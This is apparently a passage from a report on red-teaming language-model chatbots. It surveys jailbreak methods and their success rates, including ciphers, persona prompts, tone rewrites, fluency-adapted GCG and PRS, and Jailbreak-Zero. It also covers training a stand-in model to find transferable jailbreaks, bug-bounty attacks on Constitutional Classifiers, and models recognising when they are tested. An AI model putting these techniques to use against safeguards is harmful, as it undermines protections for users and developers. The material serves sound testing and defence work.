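Suppose the online bookshop's developers find out about the crossword clues, which got the chatbot to reveal an ending 10% of the time, and retrain it to refuse them. A tester then reruns the old clues to see whether the repair worked. One refusal is weak evidence, since the chatbot refused nine clues in ten before the repair. If the rate were still 10%, the chatbot would refuse thirty clues in a row only 4% of the time, so thirty straight refusals show only that the rate is probably below 10%. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 300 straight refusals to show that it is probably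 below 1%.

A fixed fault can also return when developers replace a model, rewrite its background instructions or adjust its filters. Software engineers call this a regression, and after every change they rerun a collection of old failures called a regression suite. Franco's success rates rose from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which suggests that newer models are not always safer.

The tester should also write variants. A chatbot that now refuses crossword clues may still solve an anagram of the murderer's name. If the old clues fail but new puzzles still reveal the endings, the developers taught the chatbot to recognise one kind of text without protecting the endings themselves. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023, when Claude v1.3 resisted almost all the popular role-play prompts but failed against other techniques.

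Attackers can read the same public record as testers. Copying a jailbreak from a website takes no skill, so attackers will probably try the well-known ones on a new product soon after release. These prompts are worth testing even if they look unnatural, because anyone can paste in strange text that somebody else wrote.

However, old failures are a poor guide to new ones. Uesato and colleagues reran old failures on one simulated humanoid and found nothing wrong, although it had other weaknesses.

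### Keeping a suite of known weaknesses

A useful entry in a regression suite includes the prompt, the base request, the technique, the model version and settings, the judge's criterion, and how many of the original attempts succeeded. Without that last number, the tester can't tell whether ten refusals today are an improvement. Pairing each prompt with a similar but harmless one lets the tester notice when a fix works only because the chatbot now refuses every puzzle.

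Testers can automate the rerunning with software such as garak, a widely used open-source program that Nvidia now supports. Leon Derczynski, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, first released it in June 2023. Its three main parts are a probe that carries out one attack technique, a generator that connects the probe to the model or chatbot under test, and a detector that checks whether the output counts as a successful attack. The program then produces a report. Because these parts are separate, a tester can run the same probes on last year's model and this year's, or add a probe when someone discovers a new technique.

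A suite needs regular additions, and Nvidia was still updating garak in September 2026. New entries can come from a red team's latest findings, published research and incidents in the product. Old ciphers should stay in the suite in case a later model can read them.

### Fixed lists and adaptive tests

A test suite that the tester runs unchanged is a fixed list, however large it is. In adaptive testing, the tester studies the defence, works out how it might fail and changes the prompts accordingly.

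The principle comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, such as a picture altered slightly so that a program mislabels it. Researchers kept proposing defences that others soon broke. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, blamed much of this on weak testing. Researchers would typically test a new defence against existing attacks and report that the attacks failed. But those attacks had been tuned to earlier defences, so they could fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

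Gradient masking is a standard example of a defence that blocks some attacks without removing the weakness they exploit. Many automated attacks use a model's gradients, which are numbers showing how each small change to the input would affect the output. Some defences made the gradients useless to an attacker, so these attacks stopped working, but the inputs that fooled the model still existed. An attacker who understood the defence could find them another way, for instance by sending the model many queries and studying its answers.

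Carlini and colleagues therefore call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already defined an adaptive attack as one that the tester builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the tester has to attack the new version. Two later papers support the need for adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) presents tailored attacks on thirteen published defences, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, describes language models trained on fixed sets of attacks as still susceptible to attackers who change strategy.

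Carlini and colleagues follow a rule from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except small secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as a key. Under this rule, the bookshop's tester would get to read the filter's word list. Real customers can't, so such a test may overstate today's danger. But a chatbot that withstands an attacker who has read the list should also withstand one who hasn't, though the reverse doesn't follow.

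They also recommend reporting results for each input. Suppose one attack extracts the endings of novels 1 to 5 and another those of novels 6 to 10. Each succeeds on 50% of the novels, yet an attacker who tries both gets all ten endings. If *f*(*a*, *x*) is 1 when attack *a* succeeds on request *x* and 0 otherwise, the tester should report:

average over *x* of [ maximum over *a* of *f*(*a*, *x*) ]

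Scoring only the single best attack means averaging each attack's results over all requests and taking the highest average. This score can be much lower than one that counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds on it, because different attacks can succeed on different requests. In the Scale AI study, six automated attacks together beat the DERTA defence on about twice as many requests as the best of them did alone.

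Scores from adaptive testing are hard to compare. If a skilled tester breaks this year's model in two hours and a different tester needs five hours to break next year's, the model may have improved or the second tester may be less skilled. A fixed list gives both models the same prompts, so it remains the better tool for detecting regressions.

### Seventeen attacks on the same questions

One large comparison shows how badly a fixed list can mislead. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 jailbreak methods against nine models with the same 160 forbidden questions. The questions covered 16 categories of violation from five companies' usage policies, with ten questions for each. GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies. The researchers then repeated the attacks against eight defences, mostly filters, first one at a time and then all together.

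| Method | Average, nine models | Llama 3.1 | Average with all eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, no attack | 42% | 39% | not reported |
| AIM, a popular prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| LAA, an automated search that starts from a human-written prompt | 87% | 55% | 0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 21% | 4% |
| DrAttack, which uses harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 32% | 36% |
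| TAP, repeated rewriting guided by feedback | 65% | 43% | 19% |

AIM worked on 99% of the questions put to two of the models but on none of those put to Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the same questions without any attack, so adding the famous prompt made it safer. Chu and colleagues suggest that strongly trained models detect such well-known, unvarying texts and reject them whatever question they contain. They infer this from the replies, but it fits the numbers well. A tester who ran only AIM would have found no failures in Llama 3.1.

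The 42% average for plain questions combines very different subjects. The models answered only 3% of the plain questions about illegal activities but 94% of those in a category called AI usage disclosure, which they seem to treat as nearly harmless. On average, the attacks raised the rate to 42% for illegal activities, where models normally refuse, and lowered it to 67% for AI usage disclosure, where they normally answer. Some of the drop probably comes from encodings that the weaker models could not read.

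The defences changed the ranking of the attacks. LAA was the strongest without them, but one small filter, Prompt-Guard, reduced its success rate to zero. The same filter lowered TAP's rate only from 65% to 59%. DrAttack rose from sixth without defences to first with all eight running. Chu and colleagues explain that filters easily catch attacks that start from a few human-written prompts, because these attacks produce similar texts that are unlike anything ordinary users write. The attacks that remained most effective don't start from such prompts, and the prompts they produce are more varied and read more naturally.

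So a strange prompt can be at a disadvantage once the developer has added a filter. That is a reason to include fluent prompts in a suite, but not to require every prompt to be fluent, since Zulu translations and other odd inputs still succeeded occasionally with every defence in place. The models are also old by now, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their 17 methods are a selection from more than 200.

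### Whether a failure on one model predicts a failure on another

Most public jailbreaks were discovered on somebody else's model. A tester who reuses them is relying on transfer, which means that a prompt that breaks one model also breaks another.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength as the average of its ten scores and used the highest score to decide whether it succeeded.

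They also measured how similar two models are, using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the most similar internal representations in each model. They then divided the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models by the number found in either. A score of 1 would mean that every prompt had the same 100 neighbours in both models.

A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another more accurately when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

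To test whether this was a coincidence of training, the researchers made models more similar on purpose. They trained one model on its own refusals of harmful requests and on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pairing, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked well on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. An attacker could therefore use a closed product's answers to harmless questions to train a stand-in, then search for jailbreaks on the stand-in, where the product's developer can't see them.

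*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version of the study presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports that persona prompts transfer far more often than ciphers do. It attributes this to models representing ordinary language in similar ways, while each cipher depends on some quirk of a particular model. That comparison rests on qualitative analysis, so it is less certain than the results on similarity. A simpler cause may also contribute, which is that some models may be too small to decode a cipher and so can't respond to the request hidden in it. The smallest of the 20 models had only 500 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training.

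A persona that broke a rival's chatbot is well worth trying on the bookshop's chatbot. A cipher that broke the rival's chatbot is less promising, and the bookshop should take very little reassurance if the rival's chatbot resisted one.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested one defence against both fixed lists of prompts and adaptive attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this defence, which is meant to stop universal jailbreaks. The researchers define a universal jailbreak as a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. They reason that a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so one lucky answer is of little use.

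The defence adds two classifiers to the chat model. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from a constitution, Anthropic's name for a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Much of the variety in these examples comes from known weaknesses. The developers translate and reword the examples, wrap them in existing jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old techniques.

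For the adaptive test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, in which firms pay outsiders to find flaws. About 183 took an active part. Anthropic told them how the system was designed and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A judge model compared each answer with those of a model without safety training, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

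Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but under a stricter standard that required full detail, none had more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let through text the classifier had flagged. Running a list of prompts against the classifier alone would not have exposed that error.

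The testers tried role-play, gradual build-ups, encodings and well-known templates, but in the best reports they mainly reworded the questions until they looked innocent or obtained very long answers that picked up points through volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these testers had exploited the scoring more than the classifiers. When the researchers replayed a sample of the prompts on the model without safety training, only about 16% succeeded. The testers had apparently changed many questions so much that even this model no longer gave the harmful information.

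This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, so it could not have gone into use. Anthropic has since reported on lighter versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes one that judges each reply together with the conversation around it, because reading replies in isolation had left earlier classifiers vulnerable. A first check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more compute.

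| Version | Test | Result | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 4,720 hours of human attacks | No report answered all ten questions in at least half detail | About 44% of traffic |
| Lighter version, 2025 | 5,681 attacks held back from training | Under 5% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026 | Over 1,700 hours of red teaming | No attack answered all eight questions in full detail | 0.05% of traffic |

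In 2025, the version that determined people had tried to break was unusable, and the usable version was tested on a fixed set of attacks. That set was good and included some entirely new jailbreaks and some aimed at classifiers, but nobody was adapting the prompts to this particular defence. The 2026 result is stronger because the same system had a low refusal rate and went through a long red-team exercise.

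### What hours of testing can rule out

Hours of red-teaming are a more useful measure of a strong defence than an attack success rate, which is zero if nobody breaks it. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, finding none in *T* hours would put a rough 95% upper bound on that rate of 3/*T* per hour, by the rule of three. The bound is about one per 1,570 hours for the prototype and one per 570 hours for the 2026 version. Ten people working full time put in 570 hours in about a week and a half.

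The real rate varies because testers learn as they go, and one expert may achieve more than fifty newcomers. The two exercises also used different numbers of questions and different standards of success, so the longer one is not evidence that the prototype was stronger. Sharma and colleagues add that their testers earned the money once an answer reached half the normal detail. That left testers little incentive to push further, while an attacker who wanted the information would have no reason to stop there.

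### When a public list enters training

Safety training typically relies on fixed collections of recorded attacks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. If a tester later uses the same collection, the model may pass because it has learned those texts. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that testing a model with the attacks used in its training is likely to overestimate its robustness, even if those attacks were once the strongest available.

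Llama 3.1's perfect score against AIM may result from training on that known prompt. Similar training may explain why fixed templates almost never worked on Anthropic's 2026 models in Franco's tests, while newly written persuasion did much better. The training data wasn't available for inspection in either study, and a filter or better general training could produce the same pattern.

A tester can look for the problem by writing new prompts that use the old techniques. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot gives away nothing in response to 200 published puzzle prompts, but fails on 12 of 200 new ones. By the rule of three, its failure rate on the published prompts is probably below 1.5%, so the 6% rate on the new ones is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison works only if the new prompts are about as difficult as the old ones. The tester can also run the base requests alone, which would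 have revealed Llama 3.1's weakness immediately.

Memorised refusals still have some value, because a chatbot that rejects every published prompt will stop people who can only copy from a website, and they may be most of its attackers. But the chatbot's score on those prompts is misleading if the developer presents it as resistance to jailbreaks in general.

Keeping some prompts private helps, but private prompts that only reword a familiar trick may be too close to what the model has already learned. Sharma and colleagues reserved whole techniques and text transformations for their set of 5,681 attacks and did not use them to vary the training data. Even a private set becomes less useful over time, because when it reveals a failure, the developers will want to train on that failure, and the tester then has to find a replacement.

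## What testers miss when their prompts must look natural

Some testers are allowed to send only prompts that look natural. The requirement can be an explicit instruction, a filter that discards strange text, or softer advice such as Google's request that seed prompts resemble production traffic. Such a rule restricts the search for failures, but it also makes results easier to relate to ordinary use and may reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

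### How a naturalness rule limits a search

Suppose *X* is the set of all possible prompts, *N* is the part of it that looks natural, and *p*(*x*) is the chance that prompt *x* causes a failure. Because *N* lies inside *X*:

highest *p*(*x*) in *N* ≤ highest *p*(*x*) in *X*

A free tester can therefore reach every failure that a tester who follows the rule can reach. The rule may still save effort. If failures are more common among natural-looking prompts than among odd ones, a tester with a small budget will find more of them by staying in *N*. But a free tester can also start in *N* for that reason and look elsewhere later.

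The types of input that drop out depend on which meaning of "natural" the rule uses. Here are four prompts that might get the online bookshop's chatbot to reveal the ending of a detective novel:

| Prompt | Rule: must be fluent | Rule: must be typical | Rule: must look innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled demand for the murderer's name | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Fluent demand for the name from someone who plans to spoil the novel | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
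| Polite question about who sits down to dinner in the last chapter | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Request in Morse code | Excluded | Excluded | Depends on whether the reviewer can read it |

A tester who must follow all three rules can't send any of these prompts. The typicality rule alone excludes three of the four, because few customers attack the chatbot.

If a rule limits testers to natural-looking prompts, a clean result applies only to those prompts. Sending more of them won't show whether a bookshop's chatbot fails on crossword clues, which the rule excludes. If the bookshop reports only that testers found no failures, readers can't tell how much of that result is due to the chatbot and how much to the rule.

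### Coverage, diversity and fidelity in Jailbreak-Zero

To find out how much testers miss when their prompts must look natural, a researcher needs a way to measure naturalness. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides one. The researchers, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, had one language model (the attacker) write prompts intended to make another (the target) break one of 14 safety policies, on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and elections. They scored the attacker on coverage, diversity and fidelity as well as its success rate.

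Their coverage measure is the share of policies, in each language tested, for which the attacker finds enough different successful prompts within a fixed budget. With *P* policies, *L* languages and *x* successful prompts for a given policy and language, it is:

coverage = (number of policy–language pairs with *x* > *N*) / (*P* × *L*)

In the English experiments, a policy counted as covered only if more than 10% of the attacker's prompts succeeded. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "covered", since a policy that the target breaks for 9% of prompts counts as uncovered.

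Diversity is the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts for a policy, averaged over the policies. Software groups the prompts by meaning and counts the groups, so the number depends on how finely the software separates the prompts.

Fidelity compares the attacker's prompts with those of real users through perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token, given the ones before it. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *q₁* to *qₙ*:

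perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *qᵢ* )

A perplexity of 40 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between 40 equally likely tokens. Hu and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, on real users' prompts from a dataset called ShareGPT, so that it would find typical user messages easy to predict. They then calculated:

fidelity = average over policies of (perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of the attacker's prompts)

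If real prompts had a perplexity of 40 and the attacker's had 80, fidelity would be 0.5. A score of 1 would mean the attacker's prompts were as predictable as real ones.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of how typical a prompt is. A real customer's misspelled message may score badly because its spelling is hard to predict, and a bland sentence that nobody would send may score well. The measure is also limited to English, because the ShareGPT prompts are in English. If the bookshop discarded every prompt that scored badly, it would probably throw out ordinary messages from its Yoruba-speaking customers.

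### The cost of making an attacker's prompts more natural

In the main experiments, the attacker model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote 20,000 English prompts per policy. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt five times. A prompt counted as successful only if a judge model found all five replies unsafe.

The researchers first steered the attacker without training it. Each time it chose a token, they mixed its probabilities with those of a model trained on user prompts:

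(1 − α) × attacker's probability + α × user model's probability

If the attacker gives an odd word a 30% chance and the user model gives it 1%, setting α to 0.2 lowers the word's chance to 24.2%. The method makes odd words rarer without banning them.

They also trained versions of the attacker on pairs of prompts. In most pairs, one prompt had succeeded every time and the other had failed in at least two of five replies, so the attacker learned to write more like the successful one. They added pairs in which both prompts had succeeded but one was closer to user text to raise fidelity, and removed near-duplicates from the training pairs to raise diversity.

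| Attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success rate | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, steered with α = 0.1 | 9 | 18.9% | 189 | 0.483 |
| Untrained, steered with α = 0.2 | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained for success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
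| Trained for success, diversity and fidelity | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Steering raised fidelity only slightly, from 0.475 to 0.498. The attacker's prompts went from roughly 2.1 times as perplexing as real ones to about 2.0 times. But the success rate fell by two-fifths, from 21.1% to 12.6%, and coverage fell from 64.3% to 57.1%, a loss of one policy. The successful prompts also covered fewer topics.

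The steered attacker still succeeded on about 2,500 of 20,000 prompts per policy (12.6%), compared with about 4,200 without steering. It isn't clear from the averages whether steering made the attacker miss any particular weakness entirely. More natural wording may not account for all of the loss. The user model learned from prompts that were presumably mostly harmless, so mixing it in may also have pulled the attacker towards harmless subjects.

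The fidelity training is a cleaner comparison, because both prompts in each fidelity pair had succeeded. It raised fidelity from 0.433 to 0.553, while the success rate fell from 56.2% to 50.9% and coverage from 13 policies to 12. This attacker, which had learned to write natural-looking jailbreaks, gained about five times as much fidelity as the steered one, whose wording was adjusted as it wrote, and lost a much smaller share of its successes. How much a tester loses by making prompts look natural therefore depends heavily on the tester's skill.

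When the researchers rewarded the attacker only for success, it got better at causing failures and its prompts became less like those of users, with fidelity falling from 0.475 to 0.433. We would expect this if a naturalness rule excludes some of the most effective prompts.

None of these attackers had to follow a strict naturalness rule. Even at a fidelity of 0.553, their prompts had about 1.8 times the perplexity of real ones. Attackers could miss many more failures if their prompts had to be indistinguishable from users' prompts, but the experiment didn't measure this.

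### Evidence for readable prompts

Some of Hu and colleagues' results also favour natural-looking prompts. The attacker trained for success, diversity and fidelity beat the untrained attacker on every measure. Training raised its success rate from 21.1% to 48.4% and its fidelity from 0.475 to 0.506. A team that improves its methods can therefore find more failures while making its prompts more natural. It would still find somewhat more without the fidelity requirement, since the attacker trained only for success and diversity succeeded 52.5% of the time.

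The researchers then compared their untrained method with published attacks. They tested both on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, the public benchmark that Scale AI's testers used.

| Attack | Low perplexity? | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, an automated search that adds a nonsense string | No | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| CipherChat, which uses ciphers | No | 10.0% | 6.5% |
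| Bijection, which teaches the model an invented code | No | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| Best-of-N, which tries many random alterations of a prompt | No | 88.7% | 78.0% |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting by a language model | Yes | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| J2, a multi-turn attack by a jailbroken model | Yes | 97.5% | 60.5% |
| Jailbreak-Zero | Yes | 99.5% | 96.0% |

The readable prompts from Jailbreak-Zero did better than every other attack, and far better than the gibberish strings from GCG, so stranger prompts are not always stronger. But readability alone predicts very little here. On Claude 3.5, success rates ranged from 3.0% to 91.2% for high-perplexity attacks and from 2.0% (for an attack based on persuasion) to 96.0% for readable ones. The second- and third-best attacks on that model both used high-perplexity text, so a tester who lacked Jailbreak-Zero and used only natural-looking prompts would have done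 no better than 66.5%.

The attacks also had unequal budgets. Jailbreak-Zero generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful request, screened them on two small open models, sent the best 30 to the target, and counted the request as successful if any of the 30 worked. When the researchers gave the methods the same attacking model and number of queries, PAIR's success rate on Claude 3.5 rose from 3% in the original comparison to 28%. Jailbreak-Zero still did better, at 92%. However, the equal-budget test included only two rivals, both of which write readable prompts, so it doesn't show how readable prompts compare with gibberish.

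GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are models from 2024. On GPT-5, released in 2025, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 14% of requests with minimal reasoning and 23% with low reasoning. It succeeded on none with medium reasoning, but most of those prompts returned an error message, and the researchers suspect that a separate safety system blocked them. The 0% may therefore reflect that system rather than the model's own behavior. The researchers did not run the unreadable attacks on GPT-5, so the comparison may not hold for newer models.

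### A fluency limit on older open models

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested a fluency rule directly. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of books, websites, code and other text. If *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of times token *b* follows token *a*, and *C*(*a*) is the number of times *a* occurs, the estimated probability of *b* after *a* is:

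*C*(*a*, *b*) / *C*(*a*)

They added 1 to each pair's count so that a pair missing from the collection would not have a probability of zero. They then calculated the perplexity of every run of eight tokens in a prompt and rejected the prompt if any run exceeded a limit. They set this limit so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

This filter rejected nearly all prompts from GCG and from PRS, a search that makes random changes to a string inside a human-written template. A tester who stopped there would have recorded success rates close to zero. Instead, the researchers adapted the attacks to use only changes that passed the filter, and averaged the results over ten open models:

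| Attack | Success without the limit | Success when adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN, designed to write fluent prompts | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR, also designed to write fluent prompts | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST, designed with fluency in mind | 10% | 10% |

Redesigning PRS to follow the rule limited the average drop in its success rate to seven percentage points. The rate fell from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B. Under a mild fluency rule, testers who only run ready-made attacks miss nearly everything that GCG and PRS could otherwise find, but they can recover most of it by adapting the attacks.

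The limit was mild because it checked only neighbouring tokens. A string of common token pairs can still make no sense as a sentence, so a human reviewer might reject prompts that passed. A stricter limit would presumably have made testers miss more failures.

The adapted PRS attack was far more effective than the attacks designed for readability, which is the opposite of Jailbreak-Zero's result against GCG. The two studies used different models, attackers and amounts of computation, so their results don't contradict each other. Boreiko and colleagues, for example, ran PAIR with an older attacking model. When Hu and colleagues replaced their attacker, Gemma 3 27B, with the older Vicuna 13B, Jailbreak-Zero's success on Claude 3.5 fell from 96.0% to 30.5%. Together, the studies support testing more than one kind of prompt, because neither readable nor odd text won in both.

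Boreiko and colleagues write that human red-teamers have missed many successful attacks that automated methods found, often unnatural ones. People are unlikely to type a string that means nothing to them, even if nobody forbids it.

### Tone as a cause of failure

Testers sometimes miss a more natural prompt. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) took 512 harmful requests from three public datasets and restated each in eleven tones, including fearful, curious, polite and threatening. For each tone, they made one version by inserting the request into a fixed template and another by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the whole request naturally. They sent both versions to 16 models and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies.

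Llama 3.2 3B had the largest rise, about 57 percentage points. It gave harmful answers to 7.0% of the HarmBench requests in their original wording and 64.5% after natural rewriting. Averaged over the 16 models, the rate of harmful answers was 10.4% for the originals, 19.8% for the templates and 36.1% for the natural rewrites.

These figures exaggerate the effect of tone, because they appear to count a request as successful if any of its eleven versions worked, while the original request had only one chance. The rates for individual tones are much lower. On HarmBench, they ranged from 2.3% for passive-aggressive prompts to 13.8% for curious ones. Only three of the eleven tones (curious, fearful and compassionate) did better than the original wording, which averaged 10.4%. Testing eleven neutral rewordings of each request could separate the effect of tone from that of repeated attempts.

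The comparison between templates and rewrites is fairer because both used the same eleven tones. On HarmBench, the natural rewrites succeeded more often than the templates for 15 of the 16 models. Panda and Rai suggest that models have learned to associate politeness, curiosity and distress with requests that deserve help, while safety training has focused on harmful requests in neutral wording. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation, but they didn't test it.

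Many of the models are small, and none is recent. The effect also shrank in larger versions of one family, Qwen 2.5. With natural rewrites, the smallest version gave harmful answers to 74.0% of the HarmBench requests and the largest to 7.0%. But the largest gave harmful answers to only 1.5% of the original requests, so a tester who used only neutral wording would have underestimated its weakness too.

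### How instructions change what testers find

Testers usually receive a naturalness rule as part of their instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how such instructions affect results. They reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 on manual red teaming and 190 on automated methods. They found 13 ways in which instructions and the exercises around them differed, including length, the use of examples and how precisely they named the harm.

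The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against each of five targets. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 were usable.

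| Feature of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| How specific the harm was | General 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, very specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of specificity varied by subject, which the averages don't show. For psychological harm, the success rate was 20.7% with general instructions, 16.0% with intermediate ones and 22.7% with very specific ones. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the rate fell as the instructions became more specific. The researchers suggest that naming a severe physical harm may have triggered refusals, while narrowing the subject in autonomy tests left the attacker fewer productive ideas.

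The evidence about specificity is experimental, because the researchers chose the harm and the level of detail for each version. The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker, because each of the five original sets either had them or didn't, and the sets with examples may have worked better for some other reason. The researchers did not assign length independently either.

Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much the results varied with each choice. A typical change of subject altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. One model could therefore look safer than another partly because their testers had different instructions. They conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't be used to certify the absence of harms that testers weren't asked to look for. The main patterns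 also appeared when they used an unnamed leading commercial model as the attacker or the target.

Feffer and colleagues did not test a naturalness rule. The closest of their 13 features is a set's guidelines on what testers may and may not do, and each version kept the guidelines of its original. A naturalness rule would plausibly change the results, since other changes to the instructions did, but the study gives no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. The researchers could test this directly by running the same 45 versions again with one added sentence that requires natural-looking prompts.

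The attackers in the study were language models, and a rule might affect people differently. Feffer and colleagues cite research from 1957 in which people gave more creative answers when told to be creative, and later work in which the effect depended on the rest of the instructions. A tester who must write like a customer may therefore think of fewer odd prompts. The bookshop's tester could also miss some natural-looking ones. Thinking of crossword clues might lead someone to try a riddle, or to ask for a small hint as a real customer might, but a tester who dismisses puzzles as unnatural may never think of those prompts.

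This effect on red-teamers is still a conjecture, and removing a naturalness rule doesn't guarantee that they will come up with odd ideas. In 2022, for example, Anthropic told its crowdworkers to be creative, yet none of their published attempts used role-play.

### The gap in an all-odd test

Sending only odd prompts would be the opposite mistake. For the bookshop, it would leave out the polite question about dinner in the last chapter. It would also leave out most of the natural rewrites that worked in Panda and Rai's tests, and the readable prompts that made Jailbreak-Zero the strongest attack on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

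Suppose the chatbot reveals an ending in response to 10% of crossword clues and 5% of polite, indirect questions. The tester suspects both weaknesses and can afford 60 prompts. If the attempts are independent, the chances of finding each flaw are:

| Test of 60 prompts | Finds the flaw with indirect questions | Finds the flaw with crossword clues |
|---|---|---|
| 60 indirect questions | 95% | 0% |
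| 60 crossword clues | 0% | 99.8% |
| 30 of each | 79% | 96% |

The mixed test is 16 percentage points less likely to find the first flaw than a test made up entirely of indirect questions, but it has a 96% chance of finding the second flaw, which the all-natural test could never find. The all-natural and all-odd tests each miss a flaw because they exclude a type of prompt, so requiring odd prompts instead of natural ones would only change which flaw stays hidden.

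A mixed test can be split unevenly. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for new risks, diversity when collecting prompts for safety training, and fidelity when estimating how often a product breaks its policies in live use. A tester can allow for all three by recording how natural each prompt is and keeping the ones that score badly. The bookshop could then report the results for its natural-looking prompts separately and still test crossword clues.

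## How unnatural prompts can mislead the tester

Unnatural prompts find failures that natural-looking ones miss, but they can also mislead the tester. A model may recognise an odd prompt as a test and behave better than it would with a customer. A jailbreak may get past a refusal and produce a wrong answer. If developers train a model on the prompts that made it fail, it may start refusing harmless requests that look similar.

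### How well models recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and tool-using tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each model a record, asked it up to five questions about where the record came from, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

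The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the company's other models.

These figures describe what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice on its own, assuming it answers honestly. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may differ from any company's own traffic.

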